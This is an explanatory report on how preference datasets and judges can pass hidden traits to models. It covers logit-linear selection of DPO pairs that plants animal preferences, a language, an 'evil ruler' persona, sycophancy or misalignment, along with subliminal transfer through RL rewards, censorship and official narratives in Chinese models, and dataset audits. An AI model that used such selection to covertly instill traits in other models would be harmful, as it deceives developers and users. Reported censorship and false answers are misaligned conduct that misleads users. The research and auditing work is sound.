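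These results are weak evidence about a dataset like UltraFeedback, whose judge gave written scores to meaningful answers. Number lists are a poor test of whether such scores carry hidden preferences on unrelated subjects.

### Keeping some pairs and discarding others

Selecting which pairs to keep can also change what a dataset teaches, even if every answer and label stays the same. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for this called logit-linear selection (LLS). LLS uses an instruction describing the desired behaviour to calculate the score above for every pair in an existing preference dataset, then keeps the highest-scoring pairs. A student model is then trained on these pairs with DPO, without the instruction.

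The explanation rests on an assumption about log-probabilities. Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of lecture notes on the research, write it as

$$\log \pi(y \mid x, s) \approx \phi(s) \cdot \psi(x, y)$$

The function $\phi$ turns a system prompt into a list of numbers, and $\psi$ turns a prompt and its answer into another list of the same length. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives approximately the log-probability of the answer. A system prompt therefore affects the log-probability of every answer through the same limited set of features.

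This is an approximation, but evidence supports it. Golowich, Liu and Shetty had earlier studied large tables of log-probabilities from several language models and found that lists of about 10,000 numbers captured most of the structure in the tables, and that longer lists steadily reduced the error. The structure was absent from untrained networks and developed during pretraining.

Write $\phi(\varnothing)$ for the model's default state, with no system prompt. The effect of the instruction is then a direction, $v = \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$, and the score of a pair becomes

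$$w \approx v \cdot \big[\psi(x, y_w) - \psi(x, y_l)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the two answers, and the score measures how far that difference points in the instruction's direction. Selecting for high scores therefore picks pairs in which the chosen answer differs from the rejected one in a way that slightly resembles how the instruction would change the model's answers.

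### Why many weak connections add up

Suppose the difference between the two responses in each pair is an arrow of length 1, pointing in a random direction in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Along the direction that stands for cats, a typical arrow extends only about 0.01 either way. The 10% of arrows that extend furthest towards cats average about 0.0175 in that direction. Adding 10,000 of these arrows together gives a total of about 175 towards cats, while their components in all the other directions mostly cancel, leaving a combined length of about 100. The sum therefore points mostly towards cats, even though each pair is nearly unrelated to them.

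In a random sample of the arrows, those pointing towards cats and those pointing away would also roughly cancel, so the imbalance comes from the selection. A person reading the selected pairs one at a time would be unlikely to notice it, because each is an ordinary pair with its original label.

The differences within real pairs do not point in random directions. If chosen answers tend to be longer, for example, that tendency also adds up, and the student learns it along with the hidden trait. Aden-Ali and colleagues give this as a reason why selection may work less well on SFT data. Example answers written for one purpose tend to share a strong direction, while the differences within preference pairs are more varied. Variety normally makes a general-purpose dataset more useful, but it also gives someone trying to instill a hidden trait more pairs to select from.

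To get from this sum to a change in behaviour, the theory must also assume that fine-tuning mainly moves the model's default state $\phi(\varnothing)$ and leaves the features of prompts and answers, $\psi$, nearly unchanged. Under this assumption, training on the selected pairs pushes the default state towards the state that the instruction would produce.

Shetty (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, states a formal version for a student that starts close to the selecting model. Under further mild conditions, any student that nearly minimises the DPO loss on the selected pairs will shift its preferences between answers, and this shift will correlate with the one the instruction would cause. The correlation is over the training pairs, and the theorem does not establish how much the student's answers will change in conversation. The change could be dramatic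 or too small to notice.

The model that selects the pairs can differ from the student. If different models represent prompts and answers in similar ways, pairs that point towards cats for one model should point roughly towards cats for another. The theory therefore predicts transfer between model families, which rarely happened with number lists.

### What the selected pairs taught

Shetty describes three tests of this prediction on Tulu 2.5, a general preference dataset for training assistants. The researchers used OLMo 2 7B to score the pairs and kept the top tenth for each target. They removed examples directly related to the target and tested the students without the instruction.

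For the animal tests, the instruction said that the model loved an animal and mentioned it in everything it wrote. The researchers removed every example that named the animal, trained the students on the rest, and asked them ten general questions, 100 times each. The students brought up the animal in answers where it was irrelevant. One student, explaining how to budget, compared personal finances to a garden and warned of "the elephant in the bushes", meaning a large unexpected bill.

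The language tests used an instruction to answer only in a particular language, and the researchers restricted the training data to English. In one case, the student answered in Spanish after training on pairs that contained no Spanish. It can't have learned the language from these pairs, so the training must have brought out an ability it already had. Syla and Li interpret all such effects as strengthening tendencies already latent in the student.

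The third instruction described an evil ruler who wanted to subordinate humanity. After training, a student model was asked how it would handle challenges to its authority as ruler of a kingdom. It recommended punishing dissent, suppressing rivals and rewriting "public narratives". A judge model counted such answers across various prompts.

Of the three, the persona is closest to an ideology because it involves a view of how power should be used, but it is also the hardest to interpret. A filter can reliably find the word "elephant" or a sentence in Spanish, but it may miss an answer that favours domination, because such an answer need not use any particular word. Some selected pairs may therefore have taught the persona fairly openly. The question about a kingdom also prompts the student to play a ruler, which it might not do in an ordinary conversation.

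*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that the selected pairs affected students with different architectures. Draganov and colleagues' students learned from hints in ordinary answers, which also transferred between model families, unlike most patterns in numbers. The two results may therefore have the same cause.

Other researchers have since used the method. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) selected subsets of the same dataset that made students sycophantic or misaligned, and these effects also passed to other student models. Sycophancy affects which opinions a model endorses, so it is more relevant to values than a liking for elephants. The study's main purpose was to recover the hidden instruction from the data.

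In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a researcher kept the 5% of pairs in a large preference dataset that scored highest for an instruction to love owls. After DPO on these pairs, the student, OLMo 2 1B, put owls into its short stories more often. The effect grew with the rank of the LoRA adapter, which is the reverse of the pattern for SFT on numbers, so a developer can't assume that a setting that suppresses one kind of hidden transfer will suppress another. The increase with rank did not appear when the researcher asked for a favourite animal in one word.

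### Could filtering do this by accident?

In all these experiments, someone picked a trait and searched for pairs that fit it. Developers usually filter for quality, but the calculation can be much the same. The rewards implied by a DPO-trained model reflect how training changed each answer's log-probability. If developers used these rewards to keep the pairs where the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one, they would be calculating the LLS score, but with the change in log-probability coming from training instead of the instruction. Any trait the filtering model acquired in training could then affect which pairs they keep.

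The theory suggests that such a filter could pass on a political leaning even if it removed every pair about politics. The effect would probably be weaker than in the experiments, because the leaning would make up only part of a quality filter's score. Accidental transfer of this kind is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by comparing students trained on data from two equally good filters with different politics.

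### A judge's scores in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers and the judge only scores them. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether those scores could pass a judge's preference for an animal to a student. The students, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, are both small models, and each wrote lists of either invented words or decimal numbers. The judge was usually a copy of the same model, given its preference through a system prompt or fine-tuning. Each list's reward was the log-probability the judge assigned to it, and GRPO then reinforced the lists that scored best within each group of eight.

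Training on such rewards changes a model in many ways unrelated to animals, since it has to learn the format and avoid invalid lists. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs from the same starting weights. In one pair, one student's judge loved sloths and the other's loved lemurs. They measured how much each student's relative preference for the two names changed, and defined the transfer, $S$, as half the difference between these changes.

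The experiment had 48 settings, which combined two students, two ways of making the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Two settings failed a check that the lists were valid. In 17 of the other 46, the student moved towards its judge's animal by more than chance would explain, after a correction for the number of tests. One more setting narrowly missed this standard. Six of the 17 used only numbers.

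The shifts were very small. A typical value of $S$, 0.035, means the odds of one animal's name over the other's differed between the two students by a factor of $e^{0.07}$, or about 1.07. The largest value, 0.082, gives a factor of about 1.18. When the researchers had students in 12 of the settings answer questions, how often they gave each name changed detectably in only two settings, by less than one percentage point, and neither change remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A user would therefore almost never notice the change in probabilities that the experiment detected.

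In two of the settings, the researchers replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values that preserved only their order. This made no detectable difference, so the ranking was enough to carry the trait. This result is relevant to preference labels because they also record only an order. The researchers then gave both students the average of the two judges' scores, and the transfer disappeared. That is reassuring but expected, since two students with identical rewards can differ only by chance.

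### The judge's model matters, and so does its wording

When Kim and Choi replaced the judge with one from the other model family, they detected no transfer in any setting. They also detected none with two 8-billion-parameter judges in eight settings where they had previously detected transfer, even though one judge came from the student's own family. These judges' scores still showed a preference for the animal, but they favoured different lists from the original judge. On the same lists, the new judges' preferences had a correlation of at most 0.12 with the original judge's.

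The failure to detect transfer suggests that this route matters less in practice than LLS, because the judge in a real pipeline is usually a different, larger model than the student. But some transfer may have gone undetected, especially since the effect is so small even with a matching judge.

The judges also responded to quite superficial features. Those reading invented words favoured strings that shared letters with the animal's name. Those reading numbers favoured larger or smaller ones depending on which animal the prompt named, and changing "You love" to "You hate" left much of this bias in place. In training, judges given the "love" prompt passed on a preference in five of six settings, those given the "hate" prompt in three, and those told only that they had "read about" the animal in two.

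The researchers then gave both judges prompts that named both animals and differed only in which one the judge liked. The trace of the preference in the judges' scores fell to a fifth or less of its previous strength. Much of the original signal had come from an animal's name appearing in the prompt, not from the attitude towards that animal.

This is a serious problem for any argument that extends results about animals to politics. A judge told to support rent caps and a judge told to oppose them would both have prompts that mention rent caps. If what passes to the student depends mostly on which subject the prompt mentions, judges with opposite political instructions might have nearly the same effect on the student.

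Kim and Choi also tried judges that valued being rude, harsh or persuasive, each paired with one that valued the opposite or a neutral manner. Across 12 settings with 40 pairs of students each, they detected transfer at some stage of training in seven settings and at the end of training in six. In two of those six, the student had moved away from the judge's trait. For example, Qwen students that wrote numbers described themselves as relatively more polite after training under judges that valued rudeness. Where the choices implied by the students' probabilities moved with the judge, they changed by at most one percentage point.

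These results extend the effect from favourite animals to manners, but they show that a judge's trait doesn't reliably predict which way the student will change. As in Magistrali's main experiment, the judge wrote no verdicts, so the results apply best to training that uses a model's log-probabilities directly as a reward.

### Raters from different countries

Human raters have no log-probabilities to share with a student model, and no starting weights in common with it. If their views reach a model through neutral conversations, it must be through the meaning and style of the answers they prefer. For instance, people from different countries might prefer different degrees of politeness, and a model could associate those differences with national opinions.

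*Subliminal preference transfer in LLMs*, a small Stanford project, looked for this in PRISM, the dataset that links ratings to the people who gave them. The researchers took raters from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, and kept only conversations in which participants could discuss anything, leaving out those about values or controversial subjects. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5 0.5B on each country's roughly 600 preference pairs.

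They compared each model's answers with those of people in all four countries, using international survey questions on subjects such as religion and the environment. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model's answers have the same distribution as the population's. All four models matched American and British opinion best, at about 0.74, and Chilean and Mexican opinion less well, at 0.70 to 0.72. The table shows how much better each model matched its own raters' country than the other three on average.

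| Raters' country | Advantage for own country |
|---|---|
| United States | +0.022 |
| United Kingdom | +0.021 |
| Mexico | −0.016 |
| Chile | −0.033 |

None of these differences was statistically reliable. The model trained on British ratings even matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the one trained on Chilean ratings. The simplest explanation is that the base model already resembled American and British opinion, and training on 600 pairs did little to change that.

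The researchers did find small differences in style between the American and British models, but only three of 22 features differed reliably. The American model used more colons and a slightly wider vocabulary, and the British one used more question marks. A classifier correctly identified which model had written a text 52.7% of the time. Always guessing "American" would have been right 51.7% of the time, because the sample had 150 American texts and 140 British ones.

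This null result is weak evidence against transfer. The model was tiny, the datasets were small, and the researchers accepted any pair whose ratings differed by at least two points. A two-point gap is well within the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found in individual PRISM participants' scores, so many of these labels may have been noise. People in each country also wrote their own prompts and saw different answers, so the text varied along with the labels, and even a positive result would have been hard to interpret.

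Other studies with human raters use subjects on which the raters can express their opinions directly. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) also uses PRISM, training a separate reward model for each country on conversations about controversial subjects and comparing its rewards with the country's survey answers. Ali and colleagues found differences between models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings, but these came from answers about gender. A better test of hidden transfer would compare liberals' and conservatives' labels on thousands of non-political pairs about which the two groups disagreed.

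### From animals to ideology

The experiments show that data can carry a trait without expressing it, and that either a judge's rankings or the choice of pairs can introduce the trait. A dataset that contains no political text is therefore not necessarily politically neutral. The experiments do not show that ordinary datasets contain hidden ideologies, or that such an ideology would have a noticeable effect.

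Political traits may transfer more easily than animal preferences. The effects of political training spread between topics, which suggests that a model represents much of the left–right division as one direction. If so, LLS should in principle be able to find ordinary pairs that push the model along it. Such pairs may also be common, because tone, deference to experts and the use of certain examples can all be associated with politics.

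Other differences suggest that the effect would be weaker or harder to detect in practice. Researchers usually give the judge or selecting model an extreme instruction, such as to think about cats all the time, while a real judge might have only a mild political leaning. They then test whether the trained model gives a single name that it rarely gave before training, so a small change is easy to detect. A model's answer on immigration depends on a lot of earlier training, and opposing positions on the issue share most of their vocabulary. Kim and Choi's results suggest that this overlap could remove most of the signal, at least when the data are meaningless strings.

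The evidence for LLS is the most relevant to politics because it involves real preference data, broad changes in behaviour and student models from different families. Anyone who accepts a filtered dataset from an unknown source can therefore reasonably worry that the selection has a hidden political effect. The evidence on judges is weaker, so it makes sense to check a judge's open preferences on contested questions before worrying about hidden signals in its rankings of unrelated answers.

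Researchers could test without much difficulty whether the choice of pairs alone can pass on a political position. They could select three sets of pairs from the same non-political dataset, one using an instruction in favour of rent caps, one using an instruction against them, and one at random as a control. They could then train student models from several families on each set and ask them open-ended questions about housing and other subjects. If the first two sets moved the students in opposite directions, that would be evidence that the selection had passed on a political position. If both only made the students talk more about rent, the selection would have passed on the topic but no position on it.

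## What is known about inherited political views in released models?

Nobody has traced a political leaning in a released model to specific preference pairs. Many released models have measurable leanings, and some of them learned from another model's answers, but that doesn't show that the answers caused the leanings. A leaning could also have come from pretraining text, a system prompt, the weights a developer started from, or government rules. The table separates these claims for five models.

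| Model | Does it show a political leaning? | Did it learn from another model's outputs? | Did those outputs cause the leaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (China) | Yes, on subjects sensitive in China | Disputed | Unlikely, since the suspected teachers are American |
| Llama 3.3 70B, after DeepSeek trained it on R1's answers | Two tests disagree | Yes | Probably, where the leaning appears |
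| Abeja's Japanese model, built on the Chinese model Qwen2.5 | Yes, in a small test | Not known | The leaning probably came with Qwen's weights |
| Olmo 3 (United States) | Yes, to the left | Yes | Not shown; the base model already had the leaning |
| Grok (United States) | Yes, but the direction varies by subject | Not known | Not shown |

### Refusals and official narratives in Chinese models

Since August 2023, Chinese regulations have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that undermines national unity or social stability. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the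 time. Some answers were false. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

Censored Chinese training text could explain part of the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models, and models refused more often in Chinese than in English. But the prompt's language made less difference than the model's country of origin. The gap also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution or weaker technology can't fully explain it. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the regulations took effect, which might explain its low rate, but so might its academic origins. Pan and Xu acknowledge that their comparison doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

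In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The test had 190 questions, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. The rates were fairly low, at 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, and 2–3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The government was also promoting American AI, and in the announcement the commerce secretary called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

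CAISI later used a larger set of questions to test Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. Testing a model in only one language can therefore miss most of its political leaning.

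*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether high refusal rates reflect only general caution about politics by changing where each request was set and keeping the rest the same. Chinese-developed models refused much more often when the setting was China than when it was a foreign or fictional place. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the planned event was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found the same pattern in Chinese internet censorship, which suppresses organising more than criticism. These results make general caution an unlikely explanation, but they don't show which stage of development produced the refusals.

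Newer models still show the pattern. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China, many of which appear in mainstream Western reporting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied with 70% of the harmless requests and 83% of those involving the critical claims. According to *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), Chinese models that handle images as well as text have moved from refusing sensitive questions to reframing them. Counting refusals may therefore become less informative.

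### Where might the Chinese leaning come from?

Whether DeepSeek trained its models on American models' outputs is disputed. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as telling reviewers that it used only web pages and e-books to train the base version of DeepSeek-V3, but that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Two US congressional committees assert that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. Even if they did, their models are unlikely to have learned Beijing's position on Taiwan from those outputs.

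American influence would be more likely to show on subjects that are not sensitive in China. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the answers of DeepSeek's R1 with those of mostly Western models. R1 differed from them on a set of 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, but not on a set of 100 about sensitive subjects in American politics. The similarity on American politics is consistent with R1 having inherited views from American models, but training on much of the same web text would also explain it. A copy of R1 hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not differ from the other models even on the Chinese questions, so results for one deployment of a model may not apply to another.

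Pretraining text is another possible source. Government media make up as much as 17.8% of web text in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), though the share is much smaller in most languages.

Post-training seems to have changed how Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, handles subjects sensitive in China. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5's base model to reproduce the chat version's internal activity on harmless text. The two models' activity then also matched on other prompts, except those about the sensitive subjects. The same procedure produced no such exception with Llama 2. The test can't show whether supervised examples, preference pairs or reinforcement learning caused the change in Qwen.

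### Models that learned from R1's answers

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train six smaller Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models had inherited R1's censorship. They collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three other models did not flag as harmful. The six smaller models censored only 0.15–0.30% of these prompts. About 97% of R1's censored answers were stock statements favourable to China, and the rest were refusals. When the researchers translated the prompts, R1 still censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

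Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found a different result with the largest of the six, a version of Llama 3.3 70B. This model refused requests in all 11 categories of subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, human rights and protests. The original Llama 3.3 70B refused requests in none of them. DeepSeek made its version by fine-tuning the original, so that training is the most likely cause of the difference. No other released model comes as close to meeting all three claims.

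The two studies may disagree because they tested different things. Naseh and colleagues took about 90% of their prompts from Reddit and Twitter, while Rager and colleagues searched for topics the model would refuse, which can uncover refusals that are rare in ordinary use. Small differences in how the teams ran the model may also have mattered. R1 usually censors by skipping its reasoning, and Naseh and colleagues got full answers to 98% of the censored prompts when they made it reason first. Neither team tested whether such differences explain the disagreement. Given this disagreement, the statement in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) that R1's censorship transfers to models distilled from it is too broad.

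Transfer of this kind is possible. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, a small Qwen model trained on them gave censored answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan. The low censorship rates in DeepSeek's own smaller models suggest that its 800,000 training examples included few such answers. In both cases, the models learned by imitating example answers, so these results provide no evidence about training on preference pairs.

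### Models built on Chinese weights

A developer who fine-tunes Qwen or DeepSeek starts with what the original model learned, so a political leaning can persist even if no teacher model wrote any of the new training data. In *Guided Intelligence*, a study funded by a Swedish government agency, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including original Chinese models and others built on them, and found that none was completely free of official Chinese narratives.

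One was a Japanese model that the company Abeja built on Qwen2.5. When the researchers asked about human rights in Xinjiang, its output included the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials. One answer contained the words "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government" and listed Alibaba Cloud as the model's developer. NurAI, a Malaysian model built on DeepSeek-V3 for Muslim users, gave a balanced answer in English about Taiwan's history. When the question contained a misplaced apostrophe, the model's answer was that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

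These examples make inheritance through the weights plausible, but the study was small. The researchers asked each question three times and judged the answers themselves, without a numerical score. Later developers can also add political restrictions of their own. A university in the United Arab Emirates built a model on Qwen2.5 that would not discuss abuses in prisons the country ran in Yemen. Alibaba had little reason to train that refusal into Qwen, so the origin of a model's weights doesn't explain all its political behaviour.

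### Attempts to remove the censorship

The American company Perplexity tried to remove R1's censorship by training it further on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics. The resulting model, R1 1776, censored none of the 10,030 prompts that Naseh and colleagues gave it.

Training R1 1776 to answer questions did not guarantee that its answers were accurate. The researchers compared them with those R1 gave when made to reason first. GPT-4.1 judged R1's answers more accurate in 58% of comparisons, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 62.5%, though both judges are models that can make mistakes. One answer from R1 1776 wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

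The removal could also fail in a compressed model. Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 with its weights stored at the usual 16 bits and at 8 bits, which saves memory. The 8-bit version refused requests in ten categories of politically sensitive subjects, while the 16-bit version refused in none of them. Perplexity had been running the compressed version in its public service and fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. Compression may have weakened the effect of the last training stage. In Liu and Xu's experiments, weakening that effect was enough to bring back an earlier leaning.

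Colville and colleagues also tested models that developers had retrained to remove censorship, and found official narratives in all of them. They looked beyond refusals, for example at answers that played down criticism of China or emphasised positive information. This test is stricter than Naseh's but depends more on the researchers' judgement. A developer who checks only whether a model will discuss Tiananmen could miss most of what they found.

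### Leanings in American models

American models differ politically from Chinese models and from each other. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in six languages, then scored how favourable each description was. The results differed between regions and languages, and the American models differed from one another on progressive values. This fits the idea that developers' choices affect a model's political views, but it doesn't show which choices do.

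Olmo 3 is the best case for tracing a leaning to its source, because its developers published the training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify samples from each stage:

| Olmo 3 training stage | Share of documents with a left or right leaning | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
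|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.0% | 1.8 |
| Later pretraining, on higher-quality text | 4.9% | 1.7 |
| SFT | 2.6% | 6.3 |
| DPO | 2.3% | 4.5 |

The researchers then compared the data with the model's views on eight policy areas, such as migration and welfare. The correlation was 0.91–0.92 for the base model, 0.96 after SFT and 0.93 after DPO. Each correlation is based on only eight points, and Ceron and colleagues stress that a correlation doesn't establish a cause. But the leaning existed before anyone trained the model on preference pairs.

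The ratio of 4.5 to 1 doesn't show which way the DPO data pushed the model either, because the published count doesn't separate chosen answers from rejected ones. The results for law and order give some reason to doubt that the push was strong. The preference data had a clearer stance on this subject than nearly all the other datasets, yet the trained model showed hardly any.

According to Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, Elon Musk's company xAI used a training document to instruct annotators working on its chatbot, Grok, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The article drew on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. It is good evidence that xAI wanted to influence Grok's politics through its annotators, but not that their work had the intended effect.

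The New York Times tested successive versions of Grok on an ideology survey. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions by July 11, 2025, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left.

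Annotators' choices may have contributed to these shifts, but xAI had also changed Grok's written instructions that month. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the new instructions told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Separating the two influences would require testing the same version of Grok with both sets of instructions, and comparing it with a version trained without the annotators' labels. Developers' stated aims, such as the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec or Musk's wish for a less "woke" chatbot, can't replace these tests.

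### How widely do developers reuse these models?

Developers used Qwen models as the base for 39% of the fine-tuned models that appeared on the sharing site Hugging Face in the first half of 2025, according to Colville and colleagues. NIST found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Download counts don't measure how many people use products built on these models, and the licences often let a company use a Chinese model without telling its customers.

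The fullest account of American companies' use of Chinese models comes from a report that the Republican chairs of two US House committees published on November 20, 2026. The report is a political document that argues for reducing dependence on Chinese AI and building American alternatives. Its evidence includes briefings and documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one could take six months.

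The chairs assert in their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), that every product made from a Chinese model carries "the original model's training and behavior". The evidence supports a weaker claim. Some models built on Qwen and DeepSeek repeat official narratives, but DeepSeek's smaller models had very low censorship rates in one of the two tests, and further training can remove much of the behaviour. Chinese industry experts quoted in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (Global Times, 2026) had called the investigation politically driven that August, but Global Times is a Chinese state outlet with its own position.

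How companies use the models also affects whether people encounter their political views. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies were using them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. A guest asking Airbnb for a refund is unlikely to encounter the model's position on Taiwan, but someone using a general chatbot built on the same weights might.

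## How can a preference dataset be checked for hidden values?

The simplest way to check a preference dataset is to read it, and that can be enough when answers openly take sides. Reading tends to fail when each pair carries only a faint sign of a trait. Training a model on the data can reveal such a trait, but this takes far more resources and works only if someone tests the model for that trait.

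| Check, from cheapest to most costly | Main cost | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the stance of both answers | A few model calls per pair | Open positions on subjects the auditor has chosen | Traits that no single answer states |
| Extract rules that predict the labels | Many model calls, or a small extra model | Habits of the judges that nobody thought to look for | Rare subjects, and the judges' actual reasons |
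| Train a reward model and probe its scores | One or more training runs | A leaning in how it scores opposed statements | Where the leaning came from, unless there is a control |
| Train a small model and a control | Several training runs and long tests | The combined effect of all the pairs | Traits that nobody tests for |

### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor samples 2,000 pairs from a dataset's prompts about housing and has a model classify the stance of every answer. In 300 pairs, one answer takes side A (for rent caps) and the other takes side B. The chosen answer takes side A in 174 of these, or 58%. The 95% interval is

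$$0.58 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{300}} = 0.58 \pm 0.056$$

or about 52% to 64%. If the judges had no preference between the sides, a split this lopsided would turn up in fewer than 1% of samples.

The interval is wide in practice. If β = 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to favor either side, then under the formula for the ideal model, a 52% tilt leads to 69% of answers favoring side A, and a 64% tilt leads to more than 99%.

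It also assumes that the 300 verdicts are independent. A few prolific workers supplied most of HH-RLHF, and in such a dataset one person's opinions could account for many of the 174. Random classification errors also shrink the measured preference. If the classifier swapped the sides in 8% of pairs, a true figure of 60% would show up as about 58%. An auditor who tests 20 topics this way should expect one false alarm on average if the judges are neutral on all of them.

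### Is it the side or the writing?

Even a solid 58% doesn't show that the judges preferred side A, because its answers may simply be better written. Suppose that readers who can't see the labels decide which answer in each pair is better written, whatever its position. Two very different situations (both invented) would give the same total:

| | Judges who ignore the side | Judges who favour side A |
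|---|---|---|
| A's answer is better written | A wins 152 of 190 (80%) | A wins 132 of 150 (88%) |
| B's answer is better written | A wins 22 of 110 (20%) | A wins 42 of 150 (28%) |
| All pairs | A wins 174 of 300 | A wins 174 of 300 |

In the first column, the better-written answer wins 80% of the time whichever side it supports, and side A wins more often only because it has more of the better-written answers. In the second column, each side has the better-written answer equally often, but that answer wins 88% of the time when it supports side A and 72% when it supports side B.

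The first situation is quite plausible, because preference training responds strongly to presentation. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) examined what training on UltraFeedback rewards. They froze two Gemma 2 models and trained a small add-on that turns labelled internal features up or down. Cancelling the add-on's changes to style features, such as lists and punctuation, raised the preference loss from 2.58 to 5.12 in the smaller model and from 2.46 to 3.21 in the larger. Cancelling its changes to features for ethics, safety and honesty raised the loss only to 2.63 and 2.67, respectively. The add-on also reduced the larger model's score on a mathematics test from 76% to zero, so it does not faithfully reproduce ordinary preference training.

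To test whether side A wins because its answers are better written, the auditor can keep only the pairs whose answers are equally well written. If side A still wins 58% of them, writing quality is no longer a good explanation. But matching shrinks the sample, and with 100 matched pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 68%, which includes an even split. If only one pair in 20 can be matched, the auditor would need 6,000 pairs to get 300 matched ones.

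A sharper test is to have a writer redo each pair with the sides swapped, so that the more polished answer argues for the opposite side, and then have the original judge compare the two new answers. Side A would then win only 42% of the time with the judges in the first column but still 58% with those in the second. The test requires access to the original judge, which is realistic for a model that is still available but not for crowdworkers from 2022. The writer must also argue both sides equally well, which GPT-3.5 may have failed to do when it wrote the political statements for Fulay and colleagues.

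Whether the judges cared about rent caps matters more for deciding if they are to blame than for predicting how the model will behave. The model can learn to associate side A with better answers even if no judge cared about the issue.

### Rules that predict the labels

Classifying stances requires the auditor to name the subject in advance. A second kind of check instead looks for whatever predicts the labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses the method of *Constitutional AI* by using an algorithm that infers, from the judgements, written principles that could have produced them.

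First, a language model suggests rules that would explain the choice in each pair, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining rule to every pair, and the algorithm counts how often the rule picks the recorded winner, picks the loser or doesn't apply. The most successful rules form the constitution. As a final test, a model tries to reproduce the labels using only the constitution.

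The recovered rules were often close to the real ones on small artificial datasets with known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs. In a harder test, the researchers reversed the labels in a set of human preferences. Without any rules, GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed labels. With rules extracted from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the labels on pairs it had not seen.

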